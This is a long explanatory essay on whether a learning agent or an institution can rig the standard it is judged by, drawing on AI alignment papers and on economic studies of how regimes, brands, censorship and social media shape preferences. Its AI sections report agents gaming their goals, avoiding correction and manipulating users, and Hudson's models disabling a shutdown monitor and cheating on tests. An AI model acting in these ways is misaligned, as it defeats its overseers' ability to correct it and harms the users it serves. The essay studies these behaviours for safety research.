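An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. For example, suppose an agent is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black, and its intended goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it will try to make black win if it plays white, and white win if it plays black. The probability that its goal will be a win for white is one half whether or not it swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because it is much easier to lose a game on purpose than to win one.

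An institution could do this too. Suppose half the towns in a region want more buses and half want fewer, and the transport office swaps the two sets of survey results. The regional average stays the same, but every town gets the opposite of what it wanted. An auditor who looked only at averages would find nothing wrong. The stronger condition excludes the swap, because a verdict the institution cannot influence has to depend on the facts about each town.

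Armstrong and colleagues also proved that every unriggable process has the same expected verdicts as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. In the uninfluenceable process they construct for the child with two independent parents, the right goal when both parents favour banking is one and a half times the banker's score minus half the doctor's. This gives the correct averages, but nobody would recognise it as something the family wants. A judge who cares what people want should therefore require the process to be uninfluenceable, not just unriggable.

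### Three envelopes

Suppose someone tells an agent to pursue whatever goal is written in an envelope. If a person wrote the goal an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If the goal is whatever will be in the envelope an hour from now, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write an easy goal and put it in. Now suppose the goal is whatever *would have been* in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in, but that doesn't change what would have been there otherwise.

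The last envelope suggests a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, however riggable it was to begin with. One chooses a default policy, π₀, and works out which histories it would produce in each environment. One then applies the original rule to those histories, and uses the result as the verdict whatever the agent actually does:

Pr(R | η₀, μ) = sum over *h* of Pr(*h* | π₀, μ) × Pr(R | *h*, ρ).

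The agent's actual policy does not appear on the right-hand side, so changing that policy can't change the verdict. If the planner's default is to build for cars, for example, the ten-year survey would have found 25 residents in favour of rail. That remains the verdict even if she builds for rail and 80 residents say they love it.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse the same construction in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, using a causal diagram with two copies of the world. In one copy the agent acts as it chooses, and in the other it follows a fixed policy that its designers consider safe. The agent's score depends on what happens in the first copy, judged by the goal people would have given it in the second. In their example, a robot is supposed to collect diamonds, but its program mistakenly rewards it for collecting rocks. A user will correct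 the program if the robot visits. Some robots would avoid the user to keep collecting rocks. But if the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there, a robot with the counterfactual goal can predict the correction, so it collects diamonds.

Their analysis assumes that the goal is private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. Institutions' goals are often not private. If a government publishes a finding that its citizens want railways, house prices near the proposed stations may rise before it has built anything. The government could then benefit from the finding itself, as well as from satisfying the want.

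### What the agents did

Armstrong and colleagues tested their ideas in a simulated version of the family. An agent starts on a small grid with money one square to the north, a stethoscope one square to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The money is worth 10 to a banker and the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. Each is worth nothing to the other profession, and every step subtracts 0.1.

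The standard agent gives the two careers equal weight until it visits a parent, then adopts the first answer it gets. The counterfactual agent's goal is always whatever the mother would say, because its default policy is to walk east to her. The researchers treated her answer as correct when scoring both agents.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own rule | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
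|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know what the mother will say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent first walks to the mother and back, because under its rule banking becomes the goal only after it has asked her.

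When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them. Until it asks, it can count half of the banker's 10 points, so it takes the money and rates its own performance at 4.9. By the correct goal, it has achieved nothing and lost points for taking a step. A school has a similar reason not to ask its former pupils about their lessons if it suspects they would call the lessons useless.

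In the third case, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. By the agent's own rule, this looks slightly better than walking farther to ask the mother, but the agent ends up with the wrong object when the parents disagree. If the parents always agree, both agents do equally well.

### Someone has to choose the default

The mother's answer is correct in these tests only because the default policy leads to her; nothing about the simulated family makes her a better authority than the father. If the default had been to walk west, his answer would have been correct. The standard agent in the third case would then have been right to ask him, and its true score would have been 5.2 instead of 2.45. In the first case, the standard agent would have fetched money for someone who should have become a doctor, and its score would have been −0.5 instead of 9.5.

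The planner is also free to choose the default, as she was with path-specific objectives. Her ten-year survey gives 25 or 80 for rail, depending on the default, and both standards are uninfluenceable. The definition can therefore rule out a standard that responds to what she does, but it doesn't determine which of two uninfluenceable standards to use. Imagining the institution absent doesn't always supply a neutral default either.

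It matters who chooses the default and when. If the planner picks it after learning how residents would respond, her choice is another action. The whole process is then riggable again, by the same margin of 55 residents, even though she cannot move a standard once she has picked it.

The default also has to include someone asking people what they want. If the simulated agent's default had been to go straight to the money, it would never have met either parent, and the verdict would have been an even split in every environment. Similarly, if a ministry runs the only survey of parents, the survey's result without the ministry is undefined until someone specifies who else would have run it.

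More recent work still needs a comparison of this kind. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting how far an AI system may shift people's preferences, instead of forbidding any influence. At each step, they measure the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under a baseline policy, and they cap both that distance and its total over time. They let the baseline vary by setting. It might be minimal intervention in some settings, but for an educational system it might be what a human tutor would do. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when discrimination, addiction or violence has already shaped the course of people's lives.

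Because this limit applies to expected preferences, it can miss the kind of influence in the chess example. A feed might be equally likely to make each user a keen driver or a keen train passenger. It could then change every user's preferences while leaving their expected preferences the same.

### A fixed standard can still reward influence

An institution that can't change the standard may still have good reason to change people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight possible goals for a system whose users' wants change over time. In the paper, the system influences someone if it makes their wants develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. One goal scores the system by the wants the person would have had without its influence, which is a counterfactual standard much like the last envelope.

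In an example adapted from Parfit, a man called Derek has being a poet as his greatest ambition, but he will never pursue it on his own. His AI assistant could persuade him to, but he would hate living as a poet. If the assistant is scored by the ambition he would have kept without its influence, it does best by persuading him to become a poet and encouraging him to remain one, however unhappy he is, because the standard excludes his new wants.

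One could forbid the system to change how people's wants develop at all. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examined, the only policy this allowed was inaction. They also considered allowing a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction when judged by every set of wants the person could come to have. This permits some welcome influence, but it too can rule out everything except inaction, so neither rule would suit a school.

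### Moving the target and moving the estimate

An institution that can't influence the wants that set the standard (the target) may still be able to influence what a judge believes those wants to be (the estimate). Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge needs to know whether most residents would have preferred rail under an agreed default, and at first thinks the chances are even. An honest survey would give the right answer 80% of the time. But the planner, who wants to build for cars, words the questions so that the survey points to rail only 50% of the time when rail is the right answer, and 10% of the time when it isn't.

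| | Chance the survey points to rail | Judge's probability of rail if it does | Judge's probability of rail if it points to cars | Average probability of rail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest survey | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Slanted survey, and the judge knows | 30% | 83% | 36% | 50% |
| Slanted survey, and the judge does not know | 30% | 80% | 20% | 38% |

What residents would have wanted is the same in every row. If the judge knows about the slant and allows for it correctly, the planner can't move the estimate in either direction on average. She can still make the survey less informative, or cancel it and leave the judge's estimate at 50%. If the judge doesn't know about the slant, the planner also moves the average estimate from 50% to 38%. The formal definition excludes this case because it assumes that whoever applies the rule understands how the environment and the agent's actions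 produce the evidence, but an outside judge of a real institution often doesn't understand this.

Wording can have effects like this in practice. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an attempt to bring people's answers closer to what a mathematical model of preference assumes. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgements.) When the researchers reworded the question to emphasise the expected change in a score, the goal they inferred from the answers matched the intended one better. Emphasising regret gave no consistent improvement. The researchers wanted a more accurate estimate, but someone with a different aim could also choose the wording.

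Honest wording does not remove a deeper limitation of the evidence. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes each person as having a potential answer for every pair of texts a researcher might ask them to compare. The researcher sees only the answer for the pair the person actually compares. Likewise, the planner's residents reveal only their answers for the district she builds.

Everitt and colleagues compare two ways of estimating a target that the agent can't influence. One, a direct learner, treats people's true goal as a hidden fact and infers it from what they say. The designer has to supply a model of how true goals lead to answers, because nobody observes the true goals. If the model is wrong, the learner may misread people it has already manipulated.

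The counterfactual method avoids this problem by predicting what people would have reported, since reports can be observed. But the prediction is reliable only if the causes of people's reports work the same way under the default as in the actual world. The method also carries over any faults in the original rule. If residents would have answered the default survey with what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear, the method tries to predict that polite answer.

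An agent with an uninfluenceable target may also go too far in trying to discover it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates a user about their preferences. A government that sincerely wanted to know what its citizens would have wanted could similarly spy on them.

### Leaving room for correction

A town that wants a permanent standard faces the same dilemma as the platform user who wants to revise an early wish. If its survey in 1950 lets the husband answer for each household, by 1975 residents may think wives should answer too. But if they can amend the rule, the council can campaign for amendments that make its record look better.

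Armstrong and colleagues accepted this difficulty. They wrote that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, "it will almost certainly be riggable", so designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to settle a great deal in advance. They hoped others would find compromises that are almost unriggable and easier to change. One could compare such compromises by how far the institution can move the expected verdict. An amendment procedure that lets the council move it by 3 residents in 100 is much safer than a survey that lets the council move it by 55 in 100.

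Everitt and colleagues point out that the counterfactual construction can also lead an agent to ignore a genuine correction if people would not have made it under the default. For example, people who live beside a new railway may discover that they care about quiet far more than they had realised. If the default was to build no railway, they would never have found this out, so the agent would ignore their discovery.

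In a forum post called *Alignment*, Oleg Trott proposed telling a future AI to do what a chosen person, as they were before superhuman AI existed, would have wanted after careful thought. Trott's answer to whether the AI would resist being switched off was "Maybe", depending on whether it thought that person would have wanted it to. So whether people in the present may correct the AI would also depend on a standard from the past.

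As a partial remedy, Everitt and colleagues suggest having the agent plan as though its learning process will never change. It then has no reason to stop people from changing that process. Hudson (2025) develops a related idea in *Corrigibility Transformation* for corrigible agents, which accept changes to their goals through designated channels. The agent can refuse any change without penalty, but its score for each action is the score it would have expected if it had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. Since the changes don't affect the score, the agent gains nothing by preventing or provoking them.

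Hudson tried this with three language models, using programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. Models that were told to pass the tests, and knew they could disable the monitor, disabled it in 73% of cases. When told to pursue the transformed goal, they disabled it in 1%. But they still tried to cheat in about 92% of cases, so they had become easier to stop without becoming better behaved. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent.

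Hudson's method removes much of the conflict between protecting a standard and keeping it open to change, because it leaves an agent no reason to resist or steer corrections. Someone still has to decide who may make the corrections, and Hudson warns that this power could be used for private ends. The people making the corrections may also have wants that the institution formed through its ordinary work. For example, a school may have shaped what many voters want by teaching them, even if it has no interest in who wins the next school board election.

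## What have experiments shown about wants formed under other institutions?

The planner's residents can live in only one of her two districts at a time, so evidence about what they would have wanted in the other must come from different people, or from the same people at another time. Economists have looked for such evidence in a country divided by foreign armies, and among families who moved to another state, students whose internet was censored, and social media users. Each result depends on who stands in for the people whose wants are in question.

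### Who can stand in?

Nobody can observe people in worlds that did not happen. In *Transformative Treatments*, the philosopher L. A. Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy call this the fundamental identification problem. A quantity is identified if the stated assumptions and a large enough sample of the available data would determine it, and here the data alone never do. Asking the residents doesn't help much, because they can only give the opinions they formed in the district they got.

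Researchers therefore ask about groups instead of individuals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of every 100 people in a town with free buses want more public transport, compared with 50 in a town without free buses. The gap of 20 has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the institution + difference that would have existed anyway.

If 62 people in the first town would have wanted more public transport even without the free buses, the buses account for 8 of the 20-person difference, and the other 12 are unrelated to the buses. A larger survey would measure the difference more precisely, but it would not show how much of it the buses caused.

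Assigning people to the two towns by lottery makes the second part zero on average. Without a lottery, researchers have to argue that the groups were comparable to begin with. In either case, what happens to one group must not affect the other, and people must not sort themselves between the groups according to what they want, whether by moving house or by dropping out of the study.

All of this is harder to defend when an institution reaches everyone. If every child in a country follows the same curriculum, the only children left to compare them with are from other countries or earlier generations, and they differ in many other ways. A pupil whose parents keep her out of civics lessons still spends the day with classmates who attend them. Families who emigrate to escape a school system are probably the ones who dislike it most, so surveys of those who remain overstate how satisfied families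 were with it.

Even a perfect lottery shows only group averages, not how each person would respond. In the two-district example, it could establish that support for rail is 25 in the car district and 80 in the rail district. Some people may be contrary and prefer whatever their own district lacks, like Elster's Londoner who longs for Paris. If nobody is contrary, 55 people prefer whichever form of transport their district has. But the same figures fit a population in which 75 people do so and 20 are contrary. The net change is 55 in both cases, so surveying separate groups cannot distinguish the two populations.

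### The vampire's bite

Paul and Healy's main argument concerns treatments that change the preferences people use to judge the treatment. In their thought experiment, psychologists randomly divide students into two groups and have a vampire bite everyone in one group. Few students want to be vampires beforehand. Afterwards, every bitten student reports a richer life and doesn't want to go back, while the others' views are unchanged.

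The experiment shows that the bite caused the students' enthusiasm for being vampires. The bite replaced their preferences with a vampire's, so their enthusiasm is not evidence that they had wanted to be vampires all along. Paul and Healy call a treatment transformative if it replaces a person's core preferences in this way. They suspect that having a child, fighting in a war, converting to a religion and training as a doctor can all do so.

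Paul and Healy's second example is real, and it is harder than the vampire example because people don't already know what the experience does. Researchers have argued for decades about whether studying economics makes people more selfish. Suppose a lottery decides who takes an introductory course, and those who take it become more selfish. The course may have indoctrinated them, or it may have removed something that kept them from making choices they had always wanted to make. Both explanations predict the same results. Measuring each student's selfishness before the course would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right. Asking the students wouldn't settle it either, since an indoctrinated student might sincerely say that the course had opened her eyes.

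Paul and Healy conclude that if a treatment is transformative, the untreated group no longer properly matches the treated one, because the treatment has in effect created a new population. This is less damaging than it sounds for estimating counterfactual preferences, because the unbitten students still show what the bitten ones would have wanted, on average, if they had not been bitten. They also accept that a lottery can establish the average effect of the economics course.

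Biting students is an outrage by the preferences of the unbitten and a kindness by those of the bitten, so the verdict depends on whose preferences are used. If a year in the rail district had merely shown people what they wanted all along, the planner would have good reason to trust the 80 who approve of it. She would have much less reason if the year had replaced what they wanted. A lottery would produce the same 80 approvals in both cases, so she couldn't use it to find out which had happened.

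### Forty-five years in another Germany

Many economists saw the division of Germany as the closest available substitute for randomly assigning people to live under communism. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used it to test whether living under a regime changes what people want from the state. Germans had lived in one country before 1945, and the victorious powers then split it for reasons unrelated to what its inhabitants wanted. After 1990, both halves lived under the same laws again. Any difference that remained might therefore be something East Germans had learned and kept, which was Bowles's sign of a changed preference.

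The data came from a large annual survey of German households. In 1997 and 2002, respondents said who should be responsible for the financial security of the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people needing care. Answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces". Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had about 11,400 yearly responses from West Germans and 7,000 from East Germans. They counted anyone who had lived in the East before reunification as East German, regardless of where they lived later.

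In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to want the state to provide all or most of this security, depending on the question. Five years later, the East German figure had fallen by 2.3 to 6.9 points. At that rate, the gap would disappear about 20 to 40 years after reunification.

The gap between East and West Germans was widest among older people. Among those born in 1930 or earlier, East Germans were between 21 and 49 points more likely than West Germans to favour the state. The gap was between 3 and 11 points among those born after 1975, who had known the communist state only as children and young teenagers. In the West, older people were, if anything, less likely than younger people to favour the state.

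An East German might want state support because he is poorer and would receive more of it, in which case communism changed his options and not his preferences. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln compared people with similar incomes and jobs, and also accounted for transfers from richer German states to poorer ones. The transfers explained about a quarter of the gap between East and West Germans. East Germans were also 11 points more likely to think that social conditions determine a person's possibilities in life, but adjusting for this belief narrowed the gap only slightly. The rest is probably closer to a preference in the strict sense, although someone who says the state should pay for old age may still be expressing a belief that private insurers will not.

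The study's baseline estimates what East Germans would have wanted, on average, if they had lived under West German institutions. It does not estimate what they would have wanted with no government shaping them, since West Germany had its own welfare state. The first measurement also came seven years after reunification, so the results include whatever East Germans learned from the upheaval of the 1990s.

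### Were the two Germanies alike to begin with?

The comparison works only if East and West Germans would have wanted similar things without the division. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, gathered county records from before the war and found that the two populations already differed. The Allies had agreed on the border in 1944, and it followed the old boundaries of German states and provinces almost everywhere, rather than the line where the armies stopped.

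| Before the war | Future West | Future East |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar share of the labour force, 1925 | 35.6% | 47.4% |
| Communist vote, December 1924 | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Vote for all left-wing parties, December 1924 | 25.4% | 40.6% |
| Women in the labour force, 1925 | 32.5% | 38.5% |

The gap in the left-wing vote is about as large as the gap Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln measured seventy years later, but voting for a left-wing party is not the same as wanting the state to pay for old age. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln noted that the largest party in the West in the 1898 elections, the Catholic Centre, was friendlier to state intervention than the Conservatives, who were strong in the East. They thought that the West had, if anything, been keener on the state at that time. They also found no significant difference in views between people from formerly Prussian regions and others.

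Migration is a more serious problem. About a fifth of the East's population left for the West between 1945 and the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961. Becker and colleagues show that the leavers were better educated than West Germans and more likely to be self-employed, and that they later wanted a smaller role for the state than even the original West Germans did. If, to use invented figures, half of the East's original population favoured state provision but only 30% of the leavers did, the share among those who stayed would be 55%, without anyone having changed their mind. Departures alone could open a 15-point gap from that starting position only if almost none of the leavers favoured state provision. So migration probably explains part of the gap, and together with the pre-war differences it could explain a good deal of it.

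Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln followed the same people from 1997 to 2002 and found that many East Germans had moved towards the Western view. Individuals' opinions should not have changed after 1990 if the gap existed only because people had sorted themselves between East and West before 1961. They attributed about two-thirds of the narrowing to people changing their minds and the rest to older people dying and younger ones growing up. This is good evidence that institutions affect such wants, but weaker evidence of how much of the original gap communism had caused.

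The age pattern is weaker evidence than it first appears, because selective migration would also make the older East Germans who stayed look different. Only people their age had been old enough to leave before the Wall went up. Becker and colleagues regard comparisons based on years under communism as more reliable than a simple comparison of East with West. They have no doubt that the regime had some lasting effect on political preferences, but they think many published estimates of the size of that effect are too high.

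The gap has not closed since 2002 as the straight-line projection implied. When the survey repeated its questions in 2017, East Germans still favoured the state more than West Germans did, and those who had answered in all three years had not, on average, moved significantly closer to West Germans since 2002. Some of the difference had also passed to people who never lived under communism, as young adults with a parent from the East were more likely than others to want the state to support families.

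Other habits changed almost at once. Before 1990, East Germans had little access to consumer credit or private investments. Research by Michael Haliassos and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, summarised by the Frankfurt institute IMFS in *Prof. Michael Haliassos in the "Journal of Monetary Economics" zum Finanzverhalten*, found that after reunification they took up the new products at a rate at least as high as West Germans'. Here the old regime seems mainly to have restricted what people could buy. But access was not always enough, even in household finance. Becker and colleagues cite another study in which East Germans still invested less in the stock market in the 2000s, especially if they came from cities that the communist state had treated as showcases.

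Knowing what Germans wanted before the division would not supply the missing baseline either. By 1997, few people alive had formed their political opinions before 1933, and nobody would choose the opinions of 1938 as a neutral standard. East Germans who changed their minds after 1990 were responding to new institutions. They moved towards the wants of people who had lived under those institutions longer, which is different from recovering wants that communism had suppressed.

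### What people buy after they move

Politics is hard to study this way because so much else changes along with a regime. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012), in *The evolution of brand preferences*, instead studied why Americans in different states buy different brands of everyday goods such as coffee and mayonnaise. They combined the purchases of about 38,000 households with records of where people had lived. Someone who grew up in one state and moved to another shops in the same stores as her new neighbours and sees the same prices and advertisements, so if she still buys different brands, her past is a likely reason.

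About 60% of the difference in brand share between the old state and the new one disappeared as soon as people moved. The rest took more than twenty years to shrink by half. If a coffee brand had 60% of the market in the old state and 30% in the new one, its share of movers' coffee purchases would fall from 60% to 42% at once, because the shops are different. Two decades later it would still be about 36%, compared with a constant 30% among their neighbours.

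This separates options from preferences more cleanly than the German study could, because the immediate drop reflects what stores stock and the slow remainder reflects what people have come to like. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that such preferences explain 40% of the geographic variation in brands' market shares, and conclude that they give established firms a durable advantage. Reaching a region early may help a company keep its customers for decades, and a survey of those customers would show that they sincerely prefer its coffee.

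The baseline is again a substitute, in this case life in another American state with a different leading brand. The comparison covers households that moved, over periods ranging from a few years to most of a lifetime. The main assumption is that movers had been typical of the state they left. If people who already shared the tastes of their new state were more likely to move there, part of the sudden change would have been present before the move, and the lasting influence of the old state would be greater than it looks. Nobody in the study grew up without brands, so it cannot show what coffee drinkers would want if no company had ever advertised to them.

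These shoppers kept a want after leaving the conditions that formed it, like the people Mattauch and Hepburn described, who still own few cars after leaving a city with good trains. Anyone who assumed that the shoppers' purchases were free of the old state's influence a year after the move would be far wrong.

### Opening a censored internet

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested the effect of deliberately removing an influence, in this case the Chinese government's blocking of many foreign news sites. They followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months. They gave randomly chosen students free tools for reaching the blocked sites, and also gave some students a few months of encouragement to read foreign news, including quizzes with prizes for correct answers.

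Free access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students who received only access did not use it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news. A censor could have cited this as proof that students did not want what he was blocking. But students who also received encouragement began reading foreign news and kept doing so after the encouragement ended. Some paid to keep their access when the free period was over. The encouraged students' knowledge of politics and attitudes towards the government also changed, and the changes lasted.

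The students who received only access show what young people raised under censorship want soon after it stops restricting them. This is a poor estimate of what they would have wanted if they had grown up without censorship, because they grew up with no habit of reading foreign newspapers and no friends who could tell them which ones were worth reading.

The encouragement was itself an influence, so the encouraged students' choices are not a neutral measure of what students would have wanted without censorship. Chen and Yang interpreted the results as showing that students had underestimated what foreign news would offer them. If so, the quizzes corrected a belief, and the students' underlying wish to be well informed may never have changed. A defender of the censor could say that the researchers paid students to acquire a taste, as a tobacco company might hand out free cigarettes. The experiment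 does not completely rule this out, for the reason Paul and Healy gave about economics courses. It does show that these students' indifference under censorship was not fixed, since a few months of encouragement ended it for many of them.

Other people's access stayed the same, so the students' parents and teachers still read censored news. Chen and Yang also found that little information spread from students with access to their roommates. The results therefore apply to several hundred newly informed students in a censored country. If the government unblocked the sites for everybody, Chinese newspapers might start covering the same stories, and people who had never sought out a foreign site would hear about them.

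### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The influence of a recent platform should be easier to remove than that of a censor the students had lived with since childhood. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between two feeds (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*). One showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The other used an algorithm to reorder these posts and add some from accounts they did not follow.

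The researchers recruited active users in the United States and paid them to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm off and of switching it on.

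| Change in percentage points | Switching on, among chronological users | Switching off, among algorithmic users |
|---|---|---|
| Giving priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Negative sentiment towards Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every effect of switching on is statistically significant, but no effect of switching off is. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and switching off moved it 0.02 in the same direction. The group that switched off had more than 3,700 people, so a reversal as large as the first effect would almost certainly have been visible. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified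 with or how warmly they felt towards each side. Some of these answers express beliefs about events, though the answer about which issues matter most is closer to a preference.

The experiment did not strictly test its headline result, that switching the algorithm off did not undo the effects of switching it on, because the two columns describe different people. Nobody in the study began with the chronological feed, switched to the algorithm and then switched back. Users of the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they were on average older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and found the same asymmetry. But they acknowledge that people who insist on controlling their own feed may also react differently to new content, and reweighting cannot remove differences the study did not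 measure.

The researchers did find a plausible mechanism. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and among political posts it favoured conservative ones. Users who switched to it began following more conservative activists. Because follows last, a user who went back to the chronological feed would have found more of those activists' posts there than before. The researchers estimated that the share of posts from conservative accounts in such a feed was 9 percentage points higher than it would have been without the weeks on the algorithm.

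A chronological feed is therefore not a neutral baseline for someone who has used the algorithm for years, because she still follows some accounts that the algorithm recommended. This may explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from switching off their algorithms during the 2020 American election. Gauthier and colleagues contrast that result with a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook altogether, and so losing both the algorithm and the followed accounts, reduced political polarisation.

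The first column estimates how seven weeks of the algorithm changed the views of people who had chosen to avoid it. The second estimates what habitual users think after seven weeks without it. Neither estimates what habitual users would think if X had never had an algorithm, which is the baseline most critics of the platform have in mind. Researchers could test reversal directly by switching the algorithm on for a random half of the chronological users, switching it off again for a random half of those, and questioning everyone a year later. Even then, every participant's feed would consist of posts by people who had learned what the algorithm rewards.

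### Leaving alone or leaving together

When an experiment takes a few people out of an institution, everyone they know is still in it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues measured how much this matters for TikTok and Instagram. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The deal might actually go ahead, so students had a reason to answer truthfully. If other students stayed on the platform, users wanted an average of about $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram.

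The researchers then asked users about a deal in which the other students at their university would leave as well. On average, users no longer wanted compensation and would have paid about $28 for everyone, including themselves, to be off TikTok, and $10 for everyone to be off Instagram.

Students had the same preferences in both questions. A typical student liked a campus without TikTok better than a campus with it, and liked both better than being the only person who had left TikTok. The $59 is largely compensation for missing what everyone else is talking about. An economist who saw only that figure would conclude that TikTok gave each user a benefit worth $59 a month, even though many users wished it did not exist.

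This is a failure of the no-spillover assumption, and it affects studies of how wants form as well as studies of what people would pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform operates in a town where 40 of every 100 teenagers would rather spend an evening with friends in person than online. If one teenager leaves the platform, she has hardly anyone to meet, so the chance that she comes to prefer going out rises only to 45%. If the platform closed for the whole town, there would be people in the park every night, and 70 of every 100 teenagers would come to prefer going out. An experiment that removed a handful of teenagers by lottery would correctly estimate the effect of leaving alone at 5 points, but the effect of having no platform would be 30 points.

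A larger experiment does not solve the problem if leavers and stayers still live in the same town. With half the teenagers off the platform, the park would be livelier for both groups. Perhaps 60 of every 100 leavers and 52 of every 100 stayers would prefer to go out. The difference would be 8 because the preferences of the stayers, who are the comparison group, would have changed too.

Researchers can get closer to what people would want without a platform by randomly choosing towns instead of individuals to lose access. Closing the platform in twenty towns and leaving it open in twenty others would capture most of the effects among friends who live near each other. It would miss the effects of a national closure, such as musicians no longer writing songs to fit short videos or a rival company moving in to fill the national market. A closure of a month or a year also wouldn't show what people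 would want if they had never had the platform, because teenagers would still have tastes and friendships that had formed online.

Bursztyn and colleagues' students had the same limitation when they imagined a campus without TikTok. They judged it by the wants they already had after years of using the platform. Their answers are conditional preferences in Jeffrey's sense, which a university needs to know when deciding whether to organise a collective break. The answers don't show what the same students would have wanted if nobody had ever built TikTok, because they would have had a different adolescence. An experiment on that question would have had to begin before they were old enough to sign up.

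## Can a model or a deliberation estimate wants that people do not yet hold?

If an experiment would have had to begin years ago, researchers can only estimate its result from what people say and do now. Political scientists have predicted what voters would want if they knew more, or informed a sample of voters and asked them. Economists have tried to work out what people want when their choices depend on a default setting, and computer scientists have built models of how recommendations change people's tastes. All these methods produce exact figures, but each needs an assumption that its own data cannot confirm.

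### Predicting what informed people would want

Surveys have long shown that most voters know little about politics. *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) describes how the political scientist Scott Althaus estimated what the same voters would want if they knew more. A researcher first surveys people about their opinion of a policy, their background, and some political facts, such as who holds certain offices. The researcher then fits a regression to estimate how a person's chance of supporting the policy varies with background and score on the factual questions. Finally, the researcher raises everyone's score to the maximum, leaves backgrounds unchanged, and averages the predicted chances of support.

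Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town of 100 people is considering a railway.

| | Residents | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Renters who know little | 50 | 40% |
| Renters who know a lot | 10 | 60% |
| Owners who know little | 10 | 30% |
| Owners who know a lot | 30 | 30% |

At present, 38 residents favour the railway. The method assumes that, if everyone were well informed, the 60 renters would support it at the same rate as well-informed renters do now (60%), and the 40 owners at the same rate as well-informed owners (30%). It therefore predicts that 48 residents would be in favour. Polling only the 40 well-informed residents would instead give about 38%, because most of them are owners.

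Larry Bartels applied a method of this kind to six American presidential elections in *Uninformed Votes* (1996). The average voter's chance of choosing a given candidate differed by about 10 percentage points from what it would have been with full information. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost 2 points better. On the policy questions that Althaus studied, information changed an individual's predicted opinion by 12.8 points on average and the public's by 6.5.

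The method assumes that well-informed and poorly informed people with the same recorded background differ only in what they know. Suppose 70% of well-informed young graduates in Britain want to stay in the European Union, compared with 50% of other young graduates. The model will predict that informing the second group would raise its support to 70%. But some of the well-informed graduates may know about the EU because they once lived in another member country, and that may also be why they like it. If living abroad explains half of the gap, teaching the others about the EU would raise their support only to 60%. A larger survey would not help unless it asked where people had lived.

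Researchers also have to decide what to hold constant. Ahlstrom-Vij used a 2017 survey of 2,194 people in Britain, which included six factual questions, to estimate how an informed public would have voted in the referendum on leaving the EU. In his main model, support for remaining rose from 49.4% to 54.5%. It rose to 55.7% when he stopped holding party identity and union membership constant, but only to 51.9% when he added a measure of authoritarian attitudes to the main model. Support rose in all three models, but the largest increase was two and a half times the smallest.

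He leaves authoritarian attitudes out of his main model because, although people may be born with a tendency towards them, what they learn early in life can affect whether it develops. Holding the attitudes constant would therefore hide part of the effect of information. But if he held nothing constant, everyone would get the same average effect, and the model would be of little use for estimating what any particular person would want. Choosing the variables is partly a judgment about what makes someone the same person, which can't be settled by regression.

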